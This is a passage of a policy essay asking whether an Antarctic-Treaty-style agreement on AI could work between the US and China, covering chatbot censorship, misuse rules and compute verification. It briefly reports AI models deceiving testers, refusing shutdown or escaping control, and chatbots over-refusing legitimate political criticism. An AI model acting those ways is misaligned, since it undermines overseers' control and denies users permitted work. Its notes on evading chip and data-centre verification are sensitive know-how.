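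Scher and colleagues also answer the objection that their plan would help authoritarian governments. They admit that officials could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but argue that having no agreement would be worse, because one to ten people might then control superintelligence. This is a substantive argument about freedom and power, and Sandel would probably approve of them making it. So even a plan aimed only at preventing extinction can't entirely avoid the subject.

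*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty less drastic than a ban. AI safety institutes, which governments have set up to test models, would audit any model that exceeded a computing power threshold. If an institute judged a risk unacceptable, its government would have to pause the model's development. Companies that rent out computing power would report on their customers, and inspectors could make surprise visits. The treaty would have to include the United States and China.

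The proposal's list of provisions deals with political values only indirectly, by leaving out subjects such as inequality and handing the main judgement to technicians. This should work well for questions such as whether a model could help build a nerve agent. But the paper also lists malicious use as a risk, and one of its examples is AI-generated fake content. An American and a Chinese institute could easily disagree about whether a forged video of a politician is a crime or a joke. The treaty would be easier to agree on if the institutes stuck to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

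A treaty can also postpone a disagreement about reasons until someone wants to lift the limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) studies how such an agreement should end. It finds that none of the eight arrangements it compares, from a 1922 naval treaty to the Paris climate agreement, specifies conditions under which its purpose has been fulfilled. Finke argues that governments have to agree on the underlying reason for a limit, as well as on the goal, to say accurately when it is safe to relax it.

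Leaving the reasons out of an agreement creates a serious difficulty, because the parties may disagree about when its limits should end. Suppose the United States accepts a limit because it fears AI that nobody can control, and China accepts the same limit because it fears unemployment and unrest. Both can obey it for years. If researchers then solve the control problem, the United States will think the limit is no longer needed, but China will still have its reason for keeping it. The Antarctic Treaty never had this problem because it has no end date, so nobody has to decide when Antarctica has been peaceful for long enough.

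Finke deliberately postpones the question. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. The conditions would have to deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and "catastrophic societal developments". Each government could see its own worry addressed in a list like this, but "societal developments" is the sort of phrase that would restart the argument about values, because one government might take it to mean mass unemployment and another a wave of protest.

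A party could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so signatories could respond if an outsider started to catch up. Leaving the Antarctic Treaty after a failed amendment takes two years' notice, which suits the slower pace of change in Antarctica.

### The case for writing rights into the text

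The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, took the opposite approach. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law names the values in its title. Parties must keep activities involving AI consistent with their human-rights obligations and protect democratic processes. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign it, in September 2024.

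The argument for including rights in an AI treaty is partly the one from Helsinki, that citizens can hold a government to the rights it has signed up to. Another argument is that an AI system may decide who gets a loan or whom the police stop, whereas a weather station in Antarctica doesn't affect anybody's freedom. On this view, a treaty that left out rights would ignore much of what makes AI important.

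Both arguments are good reasons to have a rights treaty, but they don't show that it could serve as an agreement between Washington and Beijing. China took no part in the negotiations and can join only by invitation, with the consent of every party. It was in roughly the same position with the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Even the governments that share these values limited what they promised. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and it lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, so it leaves out much of what worries people about military AI. Scholefield and colleagues list it among international efforts that many researchers consider insufficient, because so many rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

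A government can join both kinds of agreement. Britain could belong to the convention and exchange accident reports with China, and paragraph 3 of the sample clause would preserve Britain's obligations under the convention. The two would conflict if an agreement with China required Britain to do something the convention forbids, such as helping to improve a system that picks out protesters in a crowd. Britain would then have to refuse, and a without-prejudice clause wouldn't help, because the objection would be to the act itself.

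## Can values be left out when AI systems carry them?

The Soviet station at Mirny sent out weather readings that did not depend on anyone's politics or lead anyone to think the coast was Soviet. Chatbots are different because people ask them about politics. A student in Nairobi who asks a Chinese chatbot whether Taiwan is a country may get the Chinese government's position stated as fact. Governments could keep political values out of the text of an AI agreement, but the products it covered would still answer such questions.

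### What the two governments require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The rules also ban content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment, and officials can take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules.

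A national standard in force since November 2025 requires companies to submit 2,000 test questions, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia. The model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within official limits. It may refuse at most 5% of the harmless questions, so regulators evidently don't want a chatbot that refuses everything.

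The American rules apply only to what the government buys. An executive order Donald Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its one example of an ideology is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it calls an existential threat to reliable AI. Many Democrats would not call that neutral. But the order also says the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market, and companies can meet part of the requirement by disclosing the instructions they give their models.

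The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeated the two principles but left out the example. It also let agencies ask whether a company had modified its model to comply with another government's rules. The instructions lapse in December 2027 unless the office extends them. Hickok (2026) criticised them for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

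The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, then cut most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" from its standard contract clause. The clause, which became mandatory on 19 October 2026, still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that she didn't know exactly what that meant. A day later, by contrast, the Pentagon told its buyers in a memo that compliance with the White House's principles was mandatory, and gave them contract templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

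The Chinese rules reach much further than the American ones. They cover every service offered to the public on the mainland, whereas an American who dislikes the White House's idea of neutrality can use another chatbot. But neither government has tried to make its values law for the rest of the world.

### What the models answer

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. Many of the questions were about protests and dissidents that Chinese censors had suppressed. When the questions were asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models often refused to answer: BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace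 Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

The Chinese government's rules probably explain much of this gap. The gap shrank on less sensitive topics, which would be odd if the Chinese models were simply worse. A model's country of origin also mattered more than the language of the question. ChatGLM refused least, and the version tested was released before the 2023 rules took effect, though one model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu warn that their comparison can't prove the rules caused the refusals. Seven of their nine models also date from 2023.

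In April 2026, CEIAS asked four newer Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 other places, from Estonia to Venezuela, first in English and then in Mandarin. When asked how Australia sees the international order, Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, soon moved on to China's peaceful development under the leadership of the Communist Party. For the ten most sensitive topics, the table shows the share of answers in which material about China substantially displaced material about the country in the question.

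| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Questions about food and geography mostly got normal answers, except when they concerned Taiwan. When Qwen was asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, its answer began with the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

These percentages are rough. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language, used a service that sometimes adds its own instructions, and had Claude, an American model, score the answers. It tested no American models, so the results can't show how often such models would bring American positions into an answer about Estonia.

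American models also seem to have picked up some Chinese propaganda. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88% of the time for Claude Opus, 84% for GPT-4o, 73% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for Claude Sonnet. The researchers found Chinese state media in a public collection of training text, and evidence that the models had learned phrases from it. Nobody showed that Beijing had planned this, and the American companies seem to have taken in the propaganda by collecting text in bulk.

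Chinese companies' models also seem to have picked up American values. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), researchers in Hong Kong and Iran gave two standard questionnaires on morals and values to ten Chinese and ten American models, then compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Prompting them in Chinese, or telling them to answer as a Chinese person, made little difference.

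This is compatible with the other results, because the questionnaires covered general moral attitudes while the censorship studies asked about subjects on which the Chinese government has an official line. A chatbot can answer questions about fairness much as a Californian would and still repeat the Chinese foreign ministry's position on Taiwan. The evidence that models carry values is therefore strong, but those values are not always those of the company's home government.

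### Why a treaty can't freeze influence

The second paragraph of Article IV could keep a research station from counting as evidence for a territorial claim because governments can agree on what proves title to land. They can't decide by agreement how a chatbot's answer affects the person who reads it. Suppose the United States and China agreed that no chatbot's output could be a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a political position. That might stop a Chinese diplomat from arguing that Washington had accepted Beijing's view of Taiwan by letting Americans use Kimi. But a student in Nairobi would still read the chatbot's answer and be just as likely to believe it.

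A clause like that would also leave governments with the same incentive to spread their values through AI systems, whereas the Antarctic freeze removed a reason to build huts by preventing them from supporting new territorial claims. A government that wants foreigners to share its opinions gets what it wants as soon as they do, without having to convince a court.

A clause also would not preserve each side's position the way Article IV preserved Australia's. Decades of Soviet weather reports from the territory did not weaken Australia's legal claim. But an elected government's commitment to free speech depends on voters who believe in it, and if they gradually stopped believing in it, a clause reserving the government's position would do little to preserve that commitment.

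It is much less clear how strong this influence is. Pan and Xu and CEIAS measured models' answers, not whether those answers changed anyone's mind. Someone who asks about Australia and gets a party slogan may just dismiss it. An American chatbot that is slightly more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English is probably more worrying, because few users will compare the two. Still, China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, long before anyone had good measurements of this influence.

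### Leaving values to each state

Rival governments have made agreements before without freezing their efforts to influence each other's people. During the Cold War, American stations broadcast into the Soviet bloc and Soviet engineers jammed many of them, yet the two governments still agreed to limit their missiles without having to agree about radio.

An AI agreement could similarly cover only dangerous capabilities and accidents, and leave each state to govern values at home. Testers can check whether a model helps people make a nerve agent without asking it about Tiananmen Square. Existing rules on values fit this division fairly well. China's rules apply to services for the mainland public and exempt models that companies only research or use internally. The American rules apply to federal purchases.

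Chinese officials worry about some of the same dangers as American AI safety researchers. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, lists models that deceive their testers, refuse to shut down or break into outside computer systems. It also calls for work on shared guidelines for catastrophic risks.

But the same catalogue of risks includes training data that harms a model's "value alignment" and leads it to produce illegal information, which in China includes political content that would be legal in the United States. The framework is guidance, not binding law, although a Chinese legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) expected regulators to use it as a yardstick. So "AI safety" in Chinese policy covers both models that escape human control and banned political content, and an agreement that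 used the phrase without defining it would cover both too.

Political training may also affect how a model handles ordinary technical work. CEIAS mentions a test by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Adding politically sensitive context, such as saying the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities by up to 50%. An inspector who found a bug like this would have trouble explaining it without mentioning politics, even though the bug itself is not a value dispute. Negotiators could avoid this problem by requiring developers to report and fix the bug, whatever caused it.

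### When a model crosses a border

A state can govern the values of the AI systems used at home only if it controls which systems its people use. China largely has that control, but Kenya probably doesn't. Kenyans might choose a Chinese model because it is cheap and an American one because it is good at English.

China's rules don't require companies to give foreigners the official line, but CEIAS found it in answers from models available abroad. Perhaps the companies found it easier to train one model than two. Foreign restrictions can also turn up in American products. Osmonbekov reports that the Oversight Board, an independent body set up by Meta, had researchers in Australia ask ten models, most of them American, for political criticism. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws, such as China and Thailand, and 14% of those about freer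 countries. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, once on the grounds that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China, even though the test was in Australia, where it is neither. Two of the ten models refused nothing, so American companies can avoid this if they want to.

A narrow agreement would neither stop this nor make it worse. The United States and China would keep competing for users in Kenya, and Kenya could set its own rules.

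The agreement would make value disputes worse if people took it as an endorsement of the products. Suppose American and Chinese experts jointly test whether a Chinese model helps users make biological weapons, it passes, and the company advertises it in Kenya as internationally certified. An American senator could then reasonably ask why her government had endorsed a chatbot that promotes Beijing's position on Taiwan. The experts should therefore certify only what they tested, in wording that is hard to use in an advertisement.

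Governments could also require companies to disclose which country's content rules they trained a model to follow. Vought already lets American agencies ask for this. China might accept such a rule, since it publishes its requirements and describes them as good. Disclosure might be more awkward for American companies, because they would have to explain the missing flyers.

### Models that anyone can download

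Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run and change a copy. TC260 points out that people can remove an open model's safeguards, and that the developer can't then repair every copy.

This is partly good news for values, because retraining can change an open model's politics. The *Nature* researchers retrained an open model, Llama 2, on 6,400 pieces of Chinese state-scripted news, a tiny amount for AI training. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 pieces it described China as democratic, where the original had called it an autocracy. Presumably people can retrain a Chinese model in the other direction about as easily. Kenya's government or a Kenyan newspaper could change the politics of a Chinese model it liked. They couldn't do this with a closed model, which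 runs on a company's own computers. Few users will bother, though, so the original developer's choices will still reach most of them.

People can also remove the training that makes an openly released model refuse to help with a nerve agent, so an agreement on dangerous capabilities would almost certainly have to cover open release. It would have to let someone forbid publication of the most dangerous models, which raises a question of free speech. American courts have sometimes treated computer code as protected speech, and a company could argue that weights deserve the same protection. A ban limited to models that had failed a specific weapons test would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a general power to stop "unsafe" releases. It would also be harder for a government to use against a model merely because of the opinions in its output.

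Open release therefore brings one value dispute back into the agreement, over publishing technical files. The two governments may find this easier to settle than a dispute over what a chatbot should say about Tibet.

### Who counts as misusing a model?

Almost every list of AI dangers includes misuse, so negotiators might well write a rule such as "Parties shall ensure that developers prevent misuse and report it." The rule seems harmless, and both governments could probably agree to it quickly.

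Companies in China already have a similar duty. Central government rules require a company that discovers users engaging in "illegal activities" to act against them, for example by warning them or suspending their service, and to keep the records and report to the authorities. Suppose a woman in Shanghai asks a chatbot to help her write a leaflet calling for free elections. Officials could treat this as inciting people to overturn the socialist system, and the company would have to report her. Under the new rule, China could also describe the report as compliance with an international agreement that the United States had signed.

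The harm would depend on what else the agreement required. If each government only had to police misuse at home, the agreement would give China a respectable excuse for something it already does. If governments also had to help one another, China could ask an American company for the name of a user in California who had written the same leaflet. American officials would refuse. China could then accuse the United States of breaking the agreement, and it might have a decent case based on the wording.

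Cautious companies could also cause harm without a government asking them to. Some American models already refuse to criticise Xi for users in a country where doing so is legal. A vague international duty to prevent misuse would give their developers another reason to make them refuse, and the developers would probably never announce the change.

A short, closed list of what counts as "misuse" would prevent most of this. The list could be limited to helping someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or break into someone else's computers. The wording would still need care, because a rule against "unauthorised access to networks" could cover a student in Shanghai who asks how to get round China's internet filter, whereas a rule against breaking into other people's computers would not. The agreement should also state that it never requires anyone to hand over a user's name because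 of an opinion.

The sample clause reserving each side's political values would do little here. The United States could still believe in free speech, but the agreement would help to identify the woman with the leaflet. This is a practical example of Sandel's objection to neutrality, and only changing the rule itself would answer it.

### Which disputes come back

States can handle some value disputes separately because they don't need a common answer. Washington and Beijing can differ over what domestic chatbots tell their own citizens, what government offices buy and which foreign services to admit. The drawback is that a Chinese user who asks about Liu Xiaobo may still get a refusal or a lie. Defenders of a narrow agreement can say little more in its favor than that it would leave her no worse off.

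A dispute returns when the two governments have to apply one standard together, as with a rule against harmful content, or when one has to act on the other's definition of harm, as with a duty to help stop misuse. The drafters then have to settle a small part of the dispute in the text, for instance by listing only weapons and break-ins. If they can't, they should probably drop the rule.

Joint testing shows how easily value disputes can return even when the rules are narrow. American testers given access to a Chinese model to check whether it helps with biological weapons could also ask it about Tiananmen Square and publish the answer. China would want a promise that they wouldn't. But an American official who signed such a promise would have conceded something about free speech, and would certainly be criticized for it in Congress. It might be better for both sides to agree in advance on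 a complete list of questions, all about biology.

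## Do the conditions that helped the Antarctic Treaty exist for AI?

Most of the conditions that helped the Antarctic Treaty do not exist for AI. In 1959 Antarctica was remote, earned nobody much money, and had few people on it except government expeditions. AI is extremely valuable, companies build it in their own countries, and it changes within months. The last row of the table below is more mixed, because governments have more to fear from AI than they ever had from Antarctica, and fear can help or hurt an agreement.

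| Condition | Antarctica in 1959 | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize | No minerals worth extracting | Up to about $740 billion of capital spending this year by four companies |
| Separateness of the place | No permanent population and no agreed owner | Data centres inside national territory, mostly in private hands |
| Number and kind of actors | Twelve governments | Two leading states, a handful of leading companies and many followers |
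| Visibility of activity | Stations on bare ice, supplied by ship | Large data centres are easy to see, small ones and software are not |
| Pace of change | Slow | The length of task that AI can do doubles about every four months |
| Cost of a rival's cheating | Low at first, since a base takes years to matter | Possibly very high |

### What the prize is worth

In January 1956 President Eisenhower asked Alan Waterman, the head of the National Science Foundation, what the United States would get for the expense of claiming part of Antarctica. Waterman replied that very little was known about the continent's resources. Eisenhower suggested that even if someone found minerals there, the cost of extraction would make their value "highly problematical", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council*. Eisenhower, who was trying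 to balance the budget, compared claiming territory there to buying a horse without knowing what to do with it except feed it.

Unlike Antarctica when the treaty was signed, AI is already attracting heavy commercial investment. According to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on AI. A government that restrained AI would interfere with one of the largest investments in history, and the investors would object.

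How much this matters depends on what an agreement requires. Reporting accidents, or testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, would cost these companies a tiny share of that money. A low cap on the size of training runs would make much of the investment pointless.

### Whose ground it is

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty set aside disputes over who owned territory, a problem that AI agreements do not face. An American inspector could enter a Soviet station without anyone having to settle whose land it was on. A Chinese inspector at a data centre in Virginia would be on land that everyone agrees is American, in a building owned by a company. A without-prejudice clause would not give him access, because he would need permission under American law, and the company would probably oppose it.

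An inspector might also learn too much. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost identical, so an inspector would need deep access to tell them apart. But AI is used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that this access would expose valuable secrets. They contrast this with nuclear power, where an inspector can examine a reactor closely and learn very little about the country's tanks. Similarly, a visitor could search the whole Soviet station at Mirny without learning anything useful about the defence of Moscow.

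Governments have rejected inspections to protect commercial secrets before. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, recounts that the United States rejected a proposed way of checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it worried about companies' proprietary information.

Vaynman and Volpe propose creating some of the separateness that Antarctica had naturally. Military AI could run on its own kind of hardware or on isolated networks, or carry technical markers that civilian AI lacks. A "cartel" of the leading states and companies would enforce the difference. They cite long-range rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. Then the military put its missiles in hardened silos underground, while the space agencies kept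 large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

This might work for drones and missiles that use AI. It would help less with the general models that companies train, because the same model can write a shopping app and help plan an attack, and a marker on the military copy would not show what the civilian copy can do.

The Antarctic Treaty has been hard to copy even in places that resemble Antarctica much more than AI does. Musto (2019), in *Antarctic arms control as past precedent*, found that American officials at first justified the treaty's arms control as an isolated case, and that later proposals elsewhere drew broadly on it but ran into regional differences. The Wilson Center's *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* judges that the Antarctic model would be difficult to apply even to the Arctic.

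### Who would have to hold back

An AI agreement between two governments should be easier to reach than the Antarctic Treaty, which needed twelve, but it would be harder to carry out because companies do most of the work on AI. A paper from the Hoover Institution describes two barely controlled races at once, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. In 1959 a government could carry out its promises in Antarctica by giving orders to its own expedition. To carry out a promise about AI, it would have to pass laws, survive lawsuits and supervise firms that might prefer to move abroad. Governments already do this with banks and drug companies, so it is possible, but it takes longer than giving orders to an expedition.

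Developers close behind the leaders are a bigger difficulty. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. The best models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies, so seven months is also a fair guess at the gap between the best closed and open models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

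The Antarctic parties did not have to worry much about countries outside the treaty. If a thirteenth country had put up a hut in 1965, it would have taken nothing away from the other twelve, so they could start as a small group and let others join when they were ready.

### Months against decades

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks.

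The Antarctic Treaty took nineteen months from the American invitation to the signing. If METR's trend held for nineteen months, the 27 hours would grow to about a thousand, or roughly half a year of full-time work. The trend probably won't hold exactly, but even half that growth would leave negotiators with an agreement about AI systems that were no longer in use.

The rules would age too. A ban on forts means about the same today as it did in 1959, but a limit on training, measured in arithmetic operations, gets weaker every year because better methods get more ability out of the same number of operations. Someone would have to keep lowering the limit. The Antarctic system is very bad at updating its rules because the veto that protects Article IV also lets a single party block changes, as happened with a proposal to protect a penguin species.

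Speed also makes cheating more dangerous. A secret Soviet missile base begun in Antarctica in 1962 would have taken years to build and needed ships to supply it, so an inspector might well have found it half built. A secret training run could be over in a month or two. How much harm it would do is disputed. Vaynman and Volpe expect the leading powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time, with leads too short and uncertain to exploit, in which case cheating would gain little. But if one successful run can produce an AI that quickly improves itself, the cheater might gain a decisive advantage, or cause an accident that ruins everyone, including itself.

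### What inspectors could check

AI development is visible to some degree, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and a building to house them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computing is what its owner says it is and checking that nobody is hiding any. Some of the methods are much closer to ready than others.

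| What inspectors check | What it shows | What it misses | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Where the large sites are | Sites using less than about 10 megawatts | Outside researchers already do it |
| Chip counts | Who bought the chips, and roughly how many are unaccounted for | What the chips are doing | Tracing sales works now, and a full registry is fairly close |
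| Limits on training runs | Whether a known site broke the limit | Hidden sites, and progress that needs no large run | Self-reporting now, with independent proof years away |
| Visits to a site | The number of machines, the cabling and the power supply | What the machines compute, and what happens after the visit | Ready now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know about | Small or loyal teams | Ready now, but nobody knows how reliable it is |

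Owners would declare their data centres, and other governments would check the list by satellite. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre with that much power needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres, but it also needs large cooling towers to remove its heat, and few buildings of that size have them.

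A site a tenth as large can use the kind of cooling unit found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. The evidence for the 10-megawatt detection threshold is limited, since it comes mostly from one researcher's image classifier, which found every site above the threshold and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better. Electricity records help somewhat because data centres draw power steadily, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines.

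*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for unauthorized data centers. Tracking is unusually practical because few companies supply the key equipment and parts. The Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory.

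So far researchers have had to trace AI chips by working backwards from sales. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million chips with no known owner. The chips' locations are less well known. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total, though it looked only for the largest sites.

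Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a method that could help verify a chip's location by timing how long it takes to answer a coded message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within a thousandth of a second cannot be in Shenzhen. A few dozen servers would be enough, at an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years. Ansari rates the software version as near-term but says a version that could resist serious tampering still needs research.

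Counting chips isn't enough to verify a limit on training runs, because a company can use the same chips to train a new model and to answer customers' questions. According to Ansari, the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures for how much computing they use.

Several methods could replace trust:

- Software can recognise training from its pattern of power and network use. It has been right 95% of the time in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it.
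- Chips could count their own operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding bugs, and they are a poor defence against an owner who wants to cheat.
- Developers could save copies of a model as it trains, so that inspectors can rerun parts of the work and see whether they get the same result. The procedures for this are still at the research stage.
- Recorders could sit on the cable between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops this idea and leaves undeclared computers entirely outside its scope.

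Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop trustworthy counters, which would then need another four years to spread widely enough. That is a very long time when capabilities double every few months.

A limit on the size of training runs also doesn't cover progress made without a large run. A developer can stay under the limit and then improve the model with further training, copy abilities from a bigger model, or use more computing power when running the finished model.

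Physical inspection has the best record of any verification method, and Ansari rates it as deployable now. It can also be done remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video walkthroughs, in which an auditor directs someone with a camera around a data centre, and rates them as relatively established but relatively invasive. It suggests that the United States first try such methods on its export controls, because they would be useful there even without a treaty.

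The visit itself would reveal less than one to Mirny, because an inspector in Antarctica can usually recognise a weapon on sight. Even in the hard cases, nuclear arms inspectors could look for a physical difference. The Soviet SS-20 missile, banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but the two carried different warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that such checks rely on measurements that experts on either side can repeat, and that no similar test yet exists for whether an AI system will do harm.

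An inspector at a data centre in Virginia could count the racks and read the power meter, but couldn't tell by looking at the machines whether they were training a model. An inspector in Antarctica would have the same trouble working out what a Chinese satellite dish was being used for, but the dish is an unusual case there, while all the equipment in a data centre presents this problem.

The easiest way to check compliance may be to ask the staff. Baker and colleagues describe six possible layers of checking. Three rely on people and need the least preparation: whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary spying. The other three rely on equipment in or around the chips. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually work on its own, but that cheats will probably be able to get round the technical ones until research has made substantial progress. The human methods have a fairly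 good record. Defectors exposed the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, and an opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear work in 2002, according to Wasil and colleagues.

### Strict limits and small rooms

Whether hidden sites matter depends on how low the limit is. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might get 40% of that.

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ operations. A thousand hidden H100s would reach it in about a month, and the building housing them could look like a supermarket from outside. Two of the other drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would set the limit at 10²⁷. Even 10,000 hidden chips, about as many as a site could hold before satellites were likely to notice it, would need about eight years to reach that.

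So a loose limit is fairly easy to police, but a strict one is very hard. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s outside a monitored building, since 16 chips would need about five years to reach the lower limit. But that ban is hard to police too, because someone still has to find an unmonitored room with a thousand chips in it.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion about the three jobs of a checking system. They think governments could control the chips in known buildings, if necessary by cutting off the power, and could track new chips as they leave the factory. Finding chips that are already hidden is the job that fails first as the limit falls. Barten also helped write a proposal for an AI treaty, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Their analysis is purely technical, though, and doesn't cover how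 the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### Stopping work that has already begun

The Antarctic parties mostly gave up things they were not doing. In October 1959 *The New York Times* warned that the Soviet Union could use launching pads in Antarctica to blackmail the whole Southern Hemisphere, but none existed there. As Beck argues, governments cared mainly about what a rival might do there one day. CSIS therefore calls the treaty a "non-armament" agreement as well as an arms control one.

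The superpowers were not sure they wanted to stay in Antarctica. In June 1957 Eisenhower thought the United States would probably need no permanent stations there after the International Geophysical Year, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council*. His defence secretary was complaining about the cost. The treaty did not close any of the existing stations.

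AI is a much harder case than Antarctica because companies would have to stop doing something they do every day. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, which is already four times their limit. A government would have to tell companies with half-finished data centres that they could no longer do what they did two years ago.

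A ban on superintelligence would resemble the ban on missile bases in Antarctica in that both prohibit something nobody has yet built. But the work leading towards superintelligence is already under way. Governments could renounce Antarctic missile bases without giving up their weather balloons, because the balloon work was not meant to lead to missiles.

States have sometimes agreed to give up weapons they already had. The United States and Russia cut their nuclear arsenals under the START treaties, and most of the world has agreed to destroy its chemical weapons. So acting late doesn't rule out an agreement. But these agreements needed much more inspection than the Antarctic Treaty did. Under the first START treaty, foreign inspectors stayed at certain missile factories around the clock and examined every vehicle large enough to hold a missile. A strict limit on AI training would need inspections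 closer to these than to a yearly visit to an Antarctic station.

The Antarctic method best fits AI uses that governments fear but do not yet depend on, because the timing is similar. Letting an AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is probably the clearest example, and also the one on which the United States and China found it easiest to agree.

### Would fear be enough?

The strongest reply is that, if Heap was right, governments signed the Antarctic Treaty because of what they stood to lose rather than because conditions were favourable. With AI, they may stand to lose much more. If fear of a scramble for Antarctica could bring Washington and Moscow together, fear of losing control of machines smarter than people should do so more easily, even if AI is valuable and the data centres are on home soil.

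Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument most carefully in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from the assumption behind the race, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of a system able to defeat any army would also be disastrous, and even if the system stayed under control, the few people running it could overthrow their own democracy. A state would have to overcome all three dangers to win.

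They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. This differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating no matter what the other does. They illustrate this with made-up scores, and the table shows the scores for one government.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 10 | 0 |
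| Government races | 2 | 1 |

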